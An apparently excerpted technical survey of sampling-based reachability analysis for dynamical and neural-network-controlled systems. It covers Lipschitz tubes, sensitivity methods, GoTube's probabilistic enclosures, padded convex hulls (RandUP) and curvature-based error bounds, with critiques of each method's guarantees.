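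A filter can also be too cautious. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses scenario optimization to bound how restrictive a filter is, but the bound depends on the sampling distribution.

Some methods avoid sampling in the final check. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic solver to bound how far the network departs from the Hamilton–Jacobi equation anywhere in the chosen region, and retrains the network on the counterexamples the solver finds. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) also formally verifies a learned safe set, but uses a second network to approximate the system's motion. The proof assumes this approximation is exact, so applying the result to the real system requires a separate bound on the approximation error.

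## A tube around each sampled trajectory

The guarantees in the last few sections bound how often a trajectory ends outside the estimated set, but not how far outside. The oldest way to bound the distance relies on trajectories that start close together staying fairly close for a while, so a single simulation also gives information about nearby trajectories.

### How fast neighbours separate

Suppose the state follows dx/dt = f(x), where f has Lipschitz constant L, and let D(t) be the distance between two trajectories at time t. Their velocities differ by at most L × D(t), so the distance grows at most at that rate, and

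D(T) ≤ e^(LT) × D(0).

If a simulation starts at x, then by Grönwall's inequality every trajectory that starts within r of x ends within e^(LT) × r of the simulated end state.

For a unit cube of starting states in n dimensions, divide each side into k equal parts and simulate from the centre of each small cube. No start is farther than √n/(2k) from a centre. For a ball of radius η around each end state to cover all the neighbours, k must be at least √n e^(LT)/(2η), so the count is

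N = ⌈ √n e^(LT) / (2η) ⌉ⁿ.

The union of these balls contains the whole reachable set. Each ball is centred on a reachable state, so the union extends at most η beyond the set, and the Hausdorff error is at most η. No probability is involved. With η = 0.1, the counts are:

| State variables | N for LT = 1 | N for LT = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 2,809 |
| 6 | about 1.5 billion | about 568 billion |

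With independent random samples, growth of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case, as Liu and colleagues prove.

For the Duffing oscillator, the bound is too large to be useful. The trajectories start near the resting point at x = 1, where L is at least 2, and run until time 100, so the factor e^(LT) is at least e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷.

### Choosing the starts for a required accuracy

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling-Based Approximation Algorithms for Reachability Analysis with Provable Guarantees*, consider systems with a control input, such as a car whose driver can steer. Each start x leads to a set of end states, one for each control signal. They assume that the Hausdorff distance between the sets for any two starts x and y is at most K‖x − y‖. They aim to find a finite set of starts whose end states together cover at least a fraction 1 − v of the reachable set's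 volume.

Their algorithm begins with a random start and keeps adding starts that are at least δ from all the earlier ones. When no more fit, every start in the original set is within δ of a chosen one. The reachable set therefore lies inside the computed set enlarged by Kδ in every direction. That enlargement multiplies the volume by at most (1 + cαKδ/n)ⁿ, where α is an upper limit on the ratio of surface area to volume and c is a constant of at least 1. Setting this factor equal to 1/(1 − v) gives the spacing

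δ = n[(1 − v)^(−1/n) − 1] / (αKc).

The number of starts is at most (3αKΔc/v)ⁿ, where Δ is the diameter of the starting set. For a car with three state variables and a unit cube as its starting set, the bound is 242 million starts when α = 6, K = 2, c = 1 and v = 10%. A regular grid that leaves no start farther than δ from a grid point needs only 912,673 points.

Liebenwein and colleagues also used a grid when they simulated such a car for one second. They compared the grid with uniform random starts on four starting sets, including a cube, a dumbbell and a lollipop. The exact reachable set is known for this car, so they could measure the share of the set's volume that each method covered. The grid covered more with fewer starts, especially on the irregular shapes, because few random starts fall in a thin part such as the lollipop's stick.

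The computed set is an inner estimate of the reachable set, which suits a planner checking whether the car can get somewhere. For a safety check, the user has to enlarge it by the margin Kδ. The volume guarantee also requires each starting state to lead to a set with positive volume. Without controls or disturbances, each starting state leads to a single point, so the computed set is finitely many points and has zero volume, although the enlarged set still contains every reachable state.

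The algorithm takes upper bounds on α, K and c as given. K is easier to bound for this car than for most systems. If two cars receive the same control signal, the difference between their headings stays constant, so in one second at v₀ metres per second the distance between them grows by at most v₀ times that difference. K = 1 + v₀ is therefore valid.

### Measuring growth along each trajectory

A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the dynamics can vary with the state, but it doesn't show whether neighbouring trajectories move together or apart. For dx/dt = −x, L is 1, so the bound on the distance between two trajectories grows as e^t, but the distance itself shrinks as e^(−t).

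Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, use the Jacobian J instead, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, limits how fast the distance between neighbours can grow, and it is negative if they approach each other. Their algorithm divides a simulation into short steps. At each step, it

1. uses L to find a rough region that contains all the neighbours during the step,
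2. computes the largest eigenvalue at the centre of that region,
3. adds an allowance for how much the Jacobian varies across the region, and
4. enlarges or shrinks the tube at the resulting rate.

L now applies only over one short step at a time, so a loose value matters much less. If the tube avoids all unsafe states, the algorithm accepts that group of starting states. If the tube touches an unsafe state, the algorithm splits the group and simulates again, unless a simulation has already shown a violation. A "safe" answer is a proof, because the simulator returns bounds on its numerical error.

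At the Duffing oscillator's resting point, L gives a growth rate of 2, while the symmetric part gives 0.48. Fan and Mitra also show that a linear change of coordinates can improve the estimate exponentially, and suitable coordinates lower the rate here to −0.025. This rate applies only near the resting point, and neighbouring trajectories separate in the chaotic motion that follows. In a worked example, *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (2018) gives a bound that shrinks as e^(−1.05t), so after two time units the tube is about an eighth of its original width.

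In *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, Donzé and Maler compute the tube's growth from the sensitivity matrix S(t), the derivative of the state at time t with respect to the starting state. S solves dS/dt = J(t)S with S(0) = I, where J(t) is the Jacobian of the dynamics along the trajectory, and standard simulation software can compute it alongside the trajectory. If all starting states lie within r of the simulated one, the tube's radius at time t is approximately ‖S(t)‖ × r. The error is at most Mr² for some constant M, and it is zero if the dynamics are affine, meaning linear plus a term that does not depend on the state.

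In an affine system with 50 state variables, two of them uncertain at the start, the method proved safety with a single trajectory in one case. With the unsafe region moved slightly, it needed 63 trajectories to find a violation.

For nonlinear systems, M matters. For example, if dx/dt = x² and the trajectory starts at 0.5, the state at time 1 is 1 and the sensitivity is 4, so r = 0.1 gives a tube of radius 0.4. The trajectory from 0.6 ends at 1.5, which is 0.1 outside the tube. With r = 0.01, the farthest trajectory ends about 0.0008 outside. Donzé and Maler used r = 0.001 for two oscillator circuits and treated the error as negligible, but acknowledged having no formal proof because M is unknown.

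In *Sensitive State-Space Exploration*, Dang, Donzé and colleagues extend the method to uncertain inputs. Splitting the input range in two gives 2^k possible signals over k time steps, so they first search for dangerous trajectories and draw tubes only around those that come near the unsafe states. On a linear system with 200 state variables, this search raised an alarm after about 125 iterations, while a search without tubes had found nothing after 50,000. The two results are not equivalent, because the search without tubes stops only at an actual violation, while an approximate tube can touch the unsafe region even when no trajectory does. The system may still be unsafe if neither search finds a problem.

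### GoTube on neural differential equations

In a neural ordinary differential equation, a neural network computes the rate of change dx/dt. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, enclose the states that such a system can reach from a ball of starting states. Their algorithm estimates the local stretching from samples:

1. Draw starts uniformly from the surface of the ball and simulate them, along with the centre. The surface is enough, because the farthest end state always comes from there.
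2. Let m be the largest distance between a sampled end state and the centre's end state. The proposed enclosure is a ball of radius μm, where μ is a tightness factor such as 1.1.
3. Around each sampled start x, find a cap, a patch of the surface on which no end state should leave the enclosure.
4. From the areas of the caps, calculate the probability that at least one of them contains the start of the farthest trajectory. If the resulting confidence is below 1 − β, draw more starts and repeat.

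The radius r of a cap solves

λr + Λr² = μm − d,

where d is the distance of x's end state from the centre's, λ = ‖S‖ is the stretching at x, and Λ limits how fast the stretching changes from one start to another. The right-hand side is the room left before the enclosure's boundary, and the left-hand side is the most that a neighbour could use up.

Suppose a system stretches all directions equally, so that Λ = 0. With μ = 1.1, each cap's radius is a tenth of the starting ball's. In three dimensions, a cap covers 0.25% of the surface and 99% confidence takes 2,116 samples, but in ten dimensions it takes about 41 billion. Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the sample count can grow very large for small μ, small β or many dimensions, but they handled a network with 16 state variables. Caps are larger where a sampled trajectory ends well inside the enclosure.

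They compared the average volume of their enclosures with the results of four deterministic tools:

| System | Best deterministic tool | GoTube, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brusselator (a chemical oscillator) | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Robot arm | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Dubins car | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Cardiac cell | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
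| Pole on a cart, first network | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| Pole on a cart, second network | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ |

Volume exaggerates the differences between the tools' enclosures for the two neural networks. In ten dimensions, a ball with three million times less volume has a radius only about 4.5 times smaller. GoTube's longer time horizons are stronger evidence in its favor. It enclosed both cart systems for ten seconds, while all four deterministic tools failed. For the Dubins car, a simple model of a car with a limited turning radius, the other tools' enclosures grew explosively after about 20 seconds, but GoTube's stayed tight for 40. GoTube simulates each sample from the start, so it does not wrap one enclosure inside another at every step.

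### When the stretching is only an estimate

GoTube's confidence depends on Λ, which it estimates from the samples, whereas the deterministic tools prove their enclosures. The proof in the appendix of the preprint, *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2021), takes random pairs of starting points, divides the difference in stretching by the distance between them, and fits an extreme value distribution to the largest ratios. Λ is a high quantile of that distribution, with a margin for sampling error.

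This limits the ratio for random pairs, but the proof applies the limit to the start of the farthest trajectory, which is not random. Suppose that, in the system with equal stretching, trajectories from a patch covering one ten-thousandth of the surface end up to twice as far out as the others. All 2,116 samples miss the patch with probability 81%. If they do, and the pairs come from those samples, Λ appears to be zero, and the algorithm reports 99% confidence in a ball with little more than half the necessary radius.

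The margin for sampling error also requires many pairs. By the preprint's formula, a 99% guarantee needs at least 105,000 independent ratios, compared with 564 for a 90% guarantee. Gruenbacher and colleagues used 20,000 samples for the Dubins car at 99%. Pairs that share a point are not independent, so these samples provide only 10,000 independent pairs, fewer than the formula requires. Even 105,000 separate pairs would have about the same 81% chance of missing a patch one hundredth as large.

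The preprint states the theorem for every starting point in the ball. The published version makes a weaker claim, which covers only the largest distance among a finite number m of points in the ball. Both versions treat each time step separately. If each of 100 steps can fail with probability 1%, the probabilities add up to 100%, which gives no guarantee for the whole tube, though the real risk is probably much lower because the steps share their samples. *TubeDAgger* (2025) uses GoTube to bound the states that a learned expert controller visits, so these gaps affect its bounds too.

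Other ways of estimating growth from data have the same weakness. The largest ratio seen in a sample cannot exceed the true Lipschitz constant, so without an added margin it is either exact or too low. If the true value of LT is 10 and the estimate is 9, the tube's radius is too small by a factor of 2.7. *DRYVR* (2017), a verification tool, learns a growth bound from simulations alone, using the theory of probably approximately correct learning. Such a bound can fail for a small share of cases, so a tube based on it is less certain than one based on the grid argument.

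### Valid constants for neural networks

If the dynamics are a neural network whose activation functions have slopes no steeper than 1, the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices is a valid Lipschitz constant L. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes this bound as requiring little computation but typically loose.

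The product of a network's spectral norms can be far larger than its Lipschitz constant, L. Let ReLU(x) be x for positive x and zero otherwise. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of its spectral norms is 2. Ten copies in sequence still return x, but the product is 1,024. In a differential equation, L is in the exponent of the bound on growth, so using 1,024 instead of 1 raises the bound over one time unit from 2.7 to about 10⁴⁴⁵.

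LipSDP gives tighter bounds. It uses known limits on each activation's slope and finds the smallest constant it can certify through semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restricts one of the matrices to be diagonal because there are known counterexamples to the original version, which allows a full matrix. Anyone using a certified constant should therefore check which version produced it.

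The 2026 review also covers methods that compute exact local Lipschitz constants, but these handle only small networks. It also includes CLEVER, which fits an extreme value distribution to sampled gradients, much as GoTube does with sampled stretching factors. The resulting estimate is tighter but is not a guaranteed bound.

Theory suggests the true constants can be far smaller than the products. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, with high probability, a random network with d inputs, h hidden layers and no biases has a Lipschitz constant of at most C√(d ln(eh)), if its layers are wide enough. Going from 10 hidden layers to 100 raises this bound by only 30%. But C is unspecified and the theorem is about random weights, so it can't certify a trained network.

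Fan and Mitra's short steps make a loose L less harmful. With L = 1,024 and steps of 0.001, the rough region in each step grows by a factor of only 2.8. But their method also needs a bound on how much the Jacobian varies within that region, and their proof requires a continuous Jacobian. A ReLU network's Jacobian is discontinuous wherever a unit switches on or off, so the proof covers only networks with smooth activation functions.

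## A neural-network controller and a padded convex hull

Balls around sampled trajectories must cover the whole starting set, including its interior. A convex estimate can work with less coverage, because a set's convex hull depends only on its outer boundary. If enough samples land near that boundary, a single margin around their hull can replace the separate balls.

RandUP, short for randomized uncertainty propagation, is a simple method built on this idea. Lew and Pavone draw N random combinations of everything uncertain, such as the starting state, parameters and disturbances, then simulate each one and take the convex hull of the resulting states at every time step. In *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021) also widen the hull by a padding η in every direction.

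Let X be the set of allowed inputs, where "input" covers every uncertain quantity. Let f be the map from an input to the state it leads to, so that Y = f(X) is the reachable set. The padded estimate is

Ŷ = hull{ f(x₁), …, f(x_N) } ⊕ B(η),

where ⊕ B(η) adds every point within η of the hull. Without padding, the estimate always lies inside the hull of Y.

### The estimate as a random set

Each draw of samples gives a different hull, so the estimate is a random set. The distribution of a random closed set is determined by the probability that it touches each closed and bounded region, just as the distribution of a random number is determined by the probability that it falls below each threshold. In the drone example with equally likely masses, the hull of ten simulated heights has a 47% probability of touching the region from the 5 m ceiling upwards, and zero probability of touching the region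 from 6 m upwards, because no flight gets that high.

Lew and Pavone's convergence theorem for the unpadded hull relies on this description and requires a positive probability of sampling near every reachable state. Lew and colleagues weakened that condition. They assume that X is closed and bounded and that f is continuous, and require only that, for every point y on the boundary of Y and every r > 0, a random input has a positive probability of leading to within r of y. Under these conditions, if the padding tends to some value as N grows, the estimate converges with probability one to the hull of Y widened by that value. For example, a padding of 1/N gives the exact hull in the limit. An engineer can therefore sample only the inputs that lead to the boundary.

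To see why the boundary is enough, take any point p in the hull of Y. In n dimensions, p is a weighted average of at most n + 1 extreme points of the hull, which are its corners if the hull is a polygon. Each extreme point lies on the boundary of Y, so a sample eventually lands within r of each one. The same weighted average of those samples lies in the sampled hull and within r of p. The proof by Lew and colleagues uses only two extreme points. That is too few for the centre of a triangle, which is not on a line between any two corners, but using n + 1 points fixes the proof.

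### A sample count for a given padding

Convergence gives no sample count, so Lew and colleagues also proved a theorem for finite N. It needs three facts about the problem:

- f has Lipschitz constant L on X.
- Every ball of radius η/(2L) centred on the boundary of X has probability at least Λ under the sampling distribution.
- Every boundary point of Y is the output of some boundary point of X.

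The proof then has four steps.

1. Cover the boundary of X with K balls of radius η/(2L), centred on that boundary. The smallest possible K is the covering number.
2. One ball contains none of the N samples with probability at most (1 − Λ)ᴺ. The probability that at least one of the K balls is empty is therefore at most K(1 − Λ)ᴺ.
3. If no ball is empty, every boundary input shares a ball with a sample. The two are at most η/L apart, so their outputs are at most η apart.
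4. By the third assumption, every boundary point of Y then lies within η of a sampled output. The padded hull is convex and contains the whole boundary of Y, so it contains Y and its hull.

To keep the failure probability at or below β, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(K/β) / (−ln(1 − Λ)).

With probability at least 1 − β, the padded hull then contains every reachable state and extends at most η beyond the hull of Y. The guarantee therefore has no missed probability ε, and it holds even if an opponent picks the worst allowed input. The sampling distribution matters only through Λ, so it need not match how often each input occurs in practice.

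The draw fails only if the samples leave part of the input boundary uncovered, whatever the system does afterwards. A successful draw is therefore enough for every time step, and for every plan an optimizer might choose after seeing the samples, provided L is valid for all of them. GoTube's confidence, by contrast, applies to each time step separately.

For a worked example, let X be a disc of radius 1 and let f have L = 1. The user wants η = 0.1 and β = 0.001, and samples uniformly on the circle that bounds the disc. The balls have radius 0.05. Each covers an arc about 0.1 long, or 1.59% of the circumference, so 64 balls are enough. The formula gives

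N ≥ ln(64/0.001) / (−ln(1 − 0.0159)) ≈ 690.

Reducing β to one in a million raises the required number of samples only to about 1,120. Reducing η to 0.01 raises it to about 8,400, because the balls become ten times smaller. If the user samples the whole disc uniformly instead of its edge, the original target requires about 8,900 samples, since few of them land near the edge. Lew and colleagues tested a stretched disc with 1,000 samples. The measured errors were all below the theorem's bounds, and they were smaller when more of the samples lay near the boundary. For a smooth curve like this circle, 690 samples are more than necessary, because the hull's flat sides stay close to the curve between samples.

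The required number of samples grows quickly with the number of uncertain inputs. For uniform sampling on the surface of a unit ball, with the same L, η and β, a simple covering bound gives about 25,000 samples in three dimensions and about 510 million in six. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, so a spacecraft with thirteen state variables and three unknown parameters counts as a three-dimensional problem, although the third assumption may then fail.

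### When boundary inputs are not enough

The third assumption is easy to violate. For example, it fails for f(x) = 1 − x² with inputs between −1 and 1. The reachable set runs from 0 to 1, but both boundary inputs map to 0. The map folds the input interval at x = 0, so the highest output comes from an interior input. Sampling only the boundary therefore gives an unpadded estimate containing just the point 0, with an error of 1 however large N is.

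Open maps, which turn every open set into an open set, can't fold in this way. They send interior inputs to interior outputs, so every boundary output must come from a boundary input. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (2022) relies on the network having a continuous inverse, and proposes open maps as a weaker condition that would also suffice.

*Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023) develops the open-map version and checks it for parts of a network. In one example, the part from the first hidden layer to the output passed the test. The first hidden layer had more neurons than the network had inputs, so for that layer the analysis had to use the entire input set. A map from two dimensions into five, for example, produces at most a thin sheet with no interior, so it can't be open. The network as a whole may still satisfy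 the boundary condition, but this test can't confirm it. The analysis still made the computed output set 10.1% narrower in one dimension and 5.3% narrower in the other.

The same difficulty arises when a system has fewer uncertain inputs than state variables. The reachable set is then usually a curve or a sheet, and every point is a boundary point, including those that come from interior inputs. Lew and colleagues' remedy is to sample all of X and cover it with balls. The theorem then holds without the third assumption, but usually requires many more samples.

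### A network steering a two-state system

Lew and colleagues tested the padded hull on a small system with a neural-network controller. The state is a position p and a velocity v, and at each time step

p → p + v + u/2,  v → v + u,

where the network computes u from p and v. The network has two layers of five neurons with ReLU activations. The starting positions run from 2.5 to 3 and the starting velocities from −0.25 to 0.25, so the inputs fill a square with sides of 0.5.

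They chose η = 0.02, β = 10⁻⁴ and L = 1. The square's edge has length 2, and 101 balls of radius 0.01 cover it. Each ball contains at least 1% of the edge, so the condition is 101 × 0.99ᴺ ≤ 10⁻⁴. This gives N ≥ 1,376, which they round up to 1,400 samples drawn uniformly from the edge.

The weak point is the value L = 1, which Lew and colleagues chose because the controller stabilizes the system. Trajectories of a stable system eventually settle, but they can move apart first. Where the network's output does not react to the state, one step of this system can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of 1.62, and four such steps by 4.24. If L were 2, the bound on the failure probability for 1,400 samples and a padding of 0.02 would rise from below 0.01% to 18%. Restoring the original confidence would take about 2,900 samples, or about 6,460 if L were 4.24.

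Lew and colleagues mention two better ways to obtain L. A formal method can compute a valid bound once, before the system runs. Alternatively, since a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, sampling its gradient in every region gives the exact constant.

The condition that allows sampling only the boundary also needs checking. On a region where the network is linear, let g_p and g_v be the slopes of u with respect to p and v. One step then multiplies areas by |1 − g_p/2 + g_v|. If the quantity inside the absolute value is positive on every region the system visits, the step does not fold the set, and boundary outputs come from boundary inputs. Lew and colleagues do not report such a check. Without it, the user has to sample the whole square, and a simple covering argument gives about 52,000 samples instead of 1,376.

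In the experiment itself, they compared the padded hull with three other methods, using 1,000 samples for each sampling-based method:

- ReachLP, a formal method, propagates bounds through the network and always encloses the reachable set. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes how splitting the starting set makes its enclosures tighter.
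- A kernel method uses the sampled states to build a function that separates reachable from unreachable states. Its estimate need not be convex.
- A bounding ball encloses the same kind of samples as the hull. Lew and colleagues label this method GoTube, but they replaced only the hull in their own algorithm, so the test compares shapes and leaves out GoTube's calculation of confidence.

The hull was the most accurate of the four and took about as long as the ball. ReachLP's sets grew looser over the nine time steps and remained looser than the hull even with the starting square split into 16 pieces.

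Tighter formal enclosures can take much longer. On the same system, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) reports 0.017 seconds for unsplit ReachLP, 43 seconds for a tighter method based on semidefinite programming, and 670 seconds for that method with splitting. The reported error fell from 1,590 to 207 and then to 12. But moderate splitting takes little time. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) reports 0.21 seconds for ReachLP with four equal pieces, for the same starting square and five time steps.

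The accuracy result is an observation that the theorem does not certify. Lew and colleagues measured errors against the unpadded hull of a million samples because the exact set was unknown. With L = 1 and the boundary condition, 1,000 samples from the square's edge would give a failure probability of at most 0.44% at a padding of 0.02. If the samples came from the whole square, which would fit the paper's description of uniform sampling, the bound would exceed 100% and so guarantee nothing. ReachLP's sets are looser, but they are guaranteed to contain every reachable state.

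### A free-flying robot at 10 updates per second

Lew and colleagues also ran the method on hardware. Their robot floats on a flat table, imitating a spacecraft's motion in two dimensions, and propels itself by releasing cold gas. It has six state variables. Its mass could be from 10 to 18 kg, depending on its payload and remaining gas, and a slight tilt of the table could add a force of up to 0.015 newtons along each axis.

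The controller repeatedly planned a path to a goal, requiring the estimated reachable set to avoid the obstacles at every planned step. With 1,000 samples and a padding of 0.03, it ran at 10 updates per second in Python. The robot reached the goal safely. A controller that assumed a mass of 14 kg and no tilt hit an obstacle, after which its planning problem had no solution.

The run shows that the method is fast enough for this robot and that accounting for the uncertainty helped, but Lew and colleagues did not calculate a failure probability for the run. With three uncertain inputs and six state variables, the boundary condition generally fails, so the samples have to cover the whole box of masses and forces.

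A rough calculation shows what 1,000 samples could certify. If each uncertain quantity is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the box is divided into 64 equal blocks, the chance that 1,000 uniform samples leave any block empty is about 1 in 100,000. If no block is empty, every input lies within one block diagonal, or 0.43, of a sample. A padding of 0.03 is then large enough if L is at most about 0.07, meaning that moving one quantity across its whole range shifts the state by no more than 0.07. The calculation also assumes the robot's linear model is correct, so model error needs a separate margin.

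Repeated planning adds a further risk. If the controller reuses the same samples, every plan depends on a single draw. If it draws new ones at every update, the failure probabilities can add up. At 1 in 100,000 per update, the total could reach 0.6% after a minute.

### Adversarial sampling

A sample that lands inside the current hull leaves the hull unchanged. Lew and Pavone therefore proposed searching for inputs that lead outside it, and called this adversarial sampling because it resembles the search for small changes that fool an image classifier. The algorithm first simulates ordinary random inputs. It gives each resulting state x the score

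(x − c)ᵀ Q (x − c),

where c is the centre of the current states and Q is the inverse of their covariance matrix. A high score means that the state is far out relative to the spread in that direction. The algorithm moves each input a short distance in the direction that raises its score fastest, returns it to the allowed set if it has left, and simulates again. The final hull contains both the old and the new states.

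This search is a heuristic that follows local slopes, so it can miss a spike that only a small, distant patch of inputs produces. The new samples also depend on the earlier ones, so they don't count towards N in the finite-sample theorem. The theorem still applies to the original random samples, and adding reachable states to their hull doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the larger hull still lies inside the hull of Y. Using half of the 1,400 simulations in the network example for the search raises the bound on the failure probability from below 0.01% to 8.9%.

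In Lew and Pavone's test on a learned model with four state variables, the search covered more of the reachable set's volume than random sampling did. It was also slower because it computes gradients through the model. The search took 648 milliseconds with 1,000 samples, while random sampling took 120 milliseconds with 10,000, although the code was not optimized.

Lew and Pavone then planned a path past three obstacles for a simulated spacecraft with thirteen state variables, using 100 initial samples and one search step. Planning took 875 milliseconds. At the two times they examined, the samples closest to an obstacle had masses and moments of inertia at the ends of their allowed ranges. They acknowledge that they could not guarantee the path's safety for every possible parameter. A simulated collision is a stronger reason to reject a plan than contact between the hull and an obstacle, because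 the plan may still be safe if only the hull touches the obstacle.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated robot arms with four, six and eight state variables, counting every simulation towards the budget. With 3,000 simulations, the search reduced the error by 39%, 36% and 31% respectively. With three simulations, it reduced the error by 8% for the four-variable arm and increased it by 5% and 3% for the other two. Liu and colleagues suggest that a small sample can cluster in a few extreme directions and leave the rest of the set poorly covered.

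In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues used a search that takes less computation and does not differentiate the simulator. With 2 to 100 simulations, it increased the error by 1% to 17%. With 3,000, it reduced the error by 59%, 21% and 13%, and the reductions were much smaller for the larger arms.

### What the convex hull hides

The theorem bounds error relative to the hull of the reachable set, so the bound excludes any holes, bends or gaps that the hull fills. For a ring with inner radius 0.9, the hull includes the centre, which is 0.9 from the nearest reachable state, and no number of samples reduces that error. As with the ellipse around the pillar, the extra area can make a planner reject a safe path, but it can't make the planner miss a collision. This is acceptable for many planners because they already replace the space around obstacles with convex regions. But a user can't rely on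 the hull to determine whether the system can reach a given state.

When the reachable set has separate pieces, Lew and Pavone recommend running the method once per piece and taking the union. The engineer can usually identify the pieces in advance, because a continuous map sends a connected set of inputs to a connected set of outputs, so separate pieces must come from separate sets of inputs, such as those for two possible payloads. A system with abrupt switches may not be continuous, and then one connected set of inputs can produce several pieces.

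Splitting a connected input set also helps. Suppose the reachable set is half of a circle of radius 1. Its hull is a half disc, which extends up to 1 away from the curve. If the user splits the inputs into four parts that each produce a quarter of the curve, the hulls extend at most 0.076 from it. With eight equal parts, they extend at most 0.019. Each part needs its own samples and its own share of β, and the number of parts grows quickly with the number of uncertain inputs.

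Another option is to go back to a separate ball around each sampled output. The union of the balls can show a hole if the hole is wide enough, but this method needs many more samples than the hull. For the disc with L = 1, η = 0.1 and β = 0.001, a simple covering bound gives about 11,600 uniform samples, while the hull needs 690 samples on the disc's edge.

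## Smooth boundaries: the same accuracy from fewer samples

In tests, the convex hull of the samples is often much closer to the true hull than its padding allows for. In *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023) call this accuracy surprising in complicated settings such as the neural-network controller, and say that finding a bound to match it is an open problem. The padded hull of Lew and colleagues relies on a covering argument, which gives an error of at most Lδ if every boundary point of the input set is within δ of a sample.

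On a circle of radius 1, the hull of the samples is much more accurate than Lδ guarantees. Suppose every point of the circle lies within 0.1 of a sample. The point farthest from the hull is halfway along the arc between two neighbouring samples. It is at most 0.1 from each of them, but at most 0.005 from the straight line joining them, which lies in the hull. With even spacing, 32 samples achieve this accuracy, whereas guaranteeing it through Lδ takes 629.

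### A bound with δ² in it

Lew and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in general when the input set and the map are smooth. If the samples lie on the boundary of the input set and every boundary point is within δ of one, the Hausdorff distance between the sampled hull and the true hull is at most

(L/R + H) δ²/2.

L is the Lipschitz constant of the map f from inputs to states, and H is the Lipschitz constant of its derivative, so H limits how sharply f can bend. R is the smoothness radius of the input set, which means a ball of radius R can roll along the whole boundary, inside and outside, and touch every point. For the circle with f(x) = x, L = R = 1 and H = 0, so the bound is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, which is the exact error.

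The input set must be connected, closed and bounded, and f must be a submersion, meaning that at every input, small changes in the input can move the output in any direction. Equivalently, the rows of the derivative matrix are linearly independent at every input, which requires at least as many inputs as outputs. The folding map f(x) = 1 − x² fails this condition at x = 0, where its derivative is zero. Submersions are open maps, so the user doesn't have to check the boundary condition of the padded-hull theorem separately.

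For a smooth differential equation, the condition holds automatically if every component of the starting state is uncertain. Running the equation backwards recovers the starting state from the end state, so a suitable change in the starting state can move the end state in any direction. The condition still holds if there are uncertain parameters as well.

The proof compares the hull with its tangent planes. Let y be a boundary point of both the reachable set and its hull, let x be the boundary input that produces y, and let z be a sample within δ of x. The sampled hull falls short at y by no more than the distance from f(z) to the tangent plane at y. To first order, moving along the boundary of the input set moves the output along that plane, which adds nothing to the distance. Two second-order effects remain:

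- The boundary of the input set curves away from its own tangent by at most δ²/(2R), and f can stretch this by a factor of L.
- The map itself bends, which adds at most Hδ²/2.

The bound is their sum. The argument works only if the hull has a tangent plane at every boundary point, even though the reachable set may not. For example, a strip with rounded ends, bent into a ring until the ends just overlap, has sharp notches where they meet. Lew and colleagues proved that taking the hull removes such irregularities. Dümbgen and Walther published a bound of δ²/R for convex sets in 1996, and the new theorem halves that bound and extends it to the hulls of nonconvex sets.

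The samples must lie exactly on the boundary of the input set. An input at a distance s inside the boundary can move the output inward by as much as Ls. This error is first-order in s, and curvature arguments cannot remove it. Lew and colleagues leave inexact samples to future work.

### How the number of samples grows

With m uncertain inputs, the boundary of the input set has m − 1 dimensions. Evenly placed samples then leave gaps of about N^(−1/(m−1)), so the error falls roughly as N^(−2/(m−1)). The number of samples still grows exponentially with m, but the exponent is half as large. To make the bound ten times smaller, the user has to multiply N by these factors:

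| Uncertain inputs m | With Lδ | With the quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 |
| 7 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 13 | 1 trillion | 1 million |

Random samples leave some larger gaps than evenly spaced ones. The covering argument for the padded hull uses at most a constant times 1/δ^(m−1) balls of radius δ/2. If the sampling density is bounded below, each sample lands in a given ball with probability at least cδ^(m−1) for some constant c. When cδ^(m−1) = 3 ln N/N, a given ball is empty with probability at most N⁻³, so the probability that at least one ball is empty shrinks at least as fast as 1/N². The error is therefore of order (ln N/N)^(2/(m−1)), slightly worse than with even spacing.

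The sample-count formula for the padded hull still applies, with a larger δ for a given N. On the unit circle, with β = 0.001, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 130 random samples instead of 690, and reaching an error of 0.01 takes 471 instead of about 8,400.

Lew and colleagues tested the bound at that second accuracy, with 100 trials for each sample size. For the circle, the predicted probability of success was close to the observed one. For an ellipse three times as long as it is wide, the predicted probability was further below the observed one. A gap between samples causes three times as much error at the ends of the ellipse as at the middle of its long sides, and the bound uses the larger figure everywhere.

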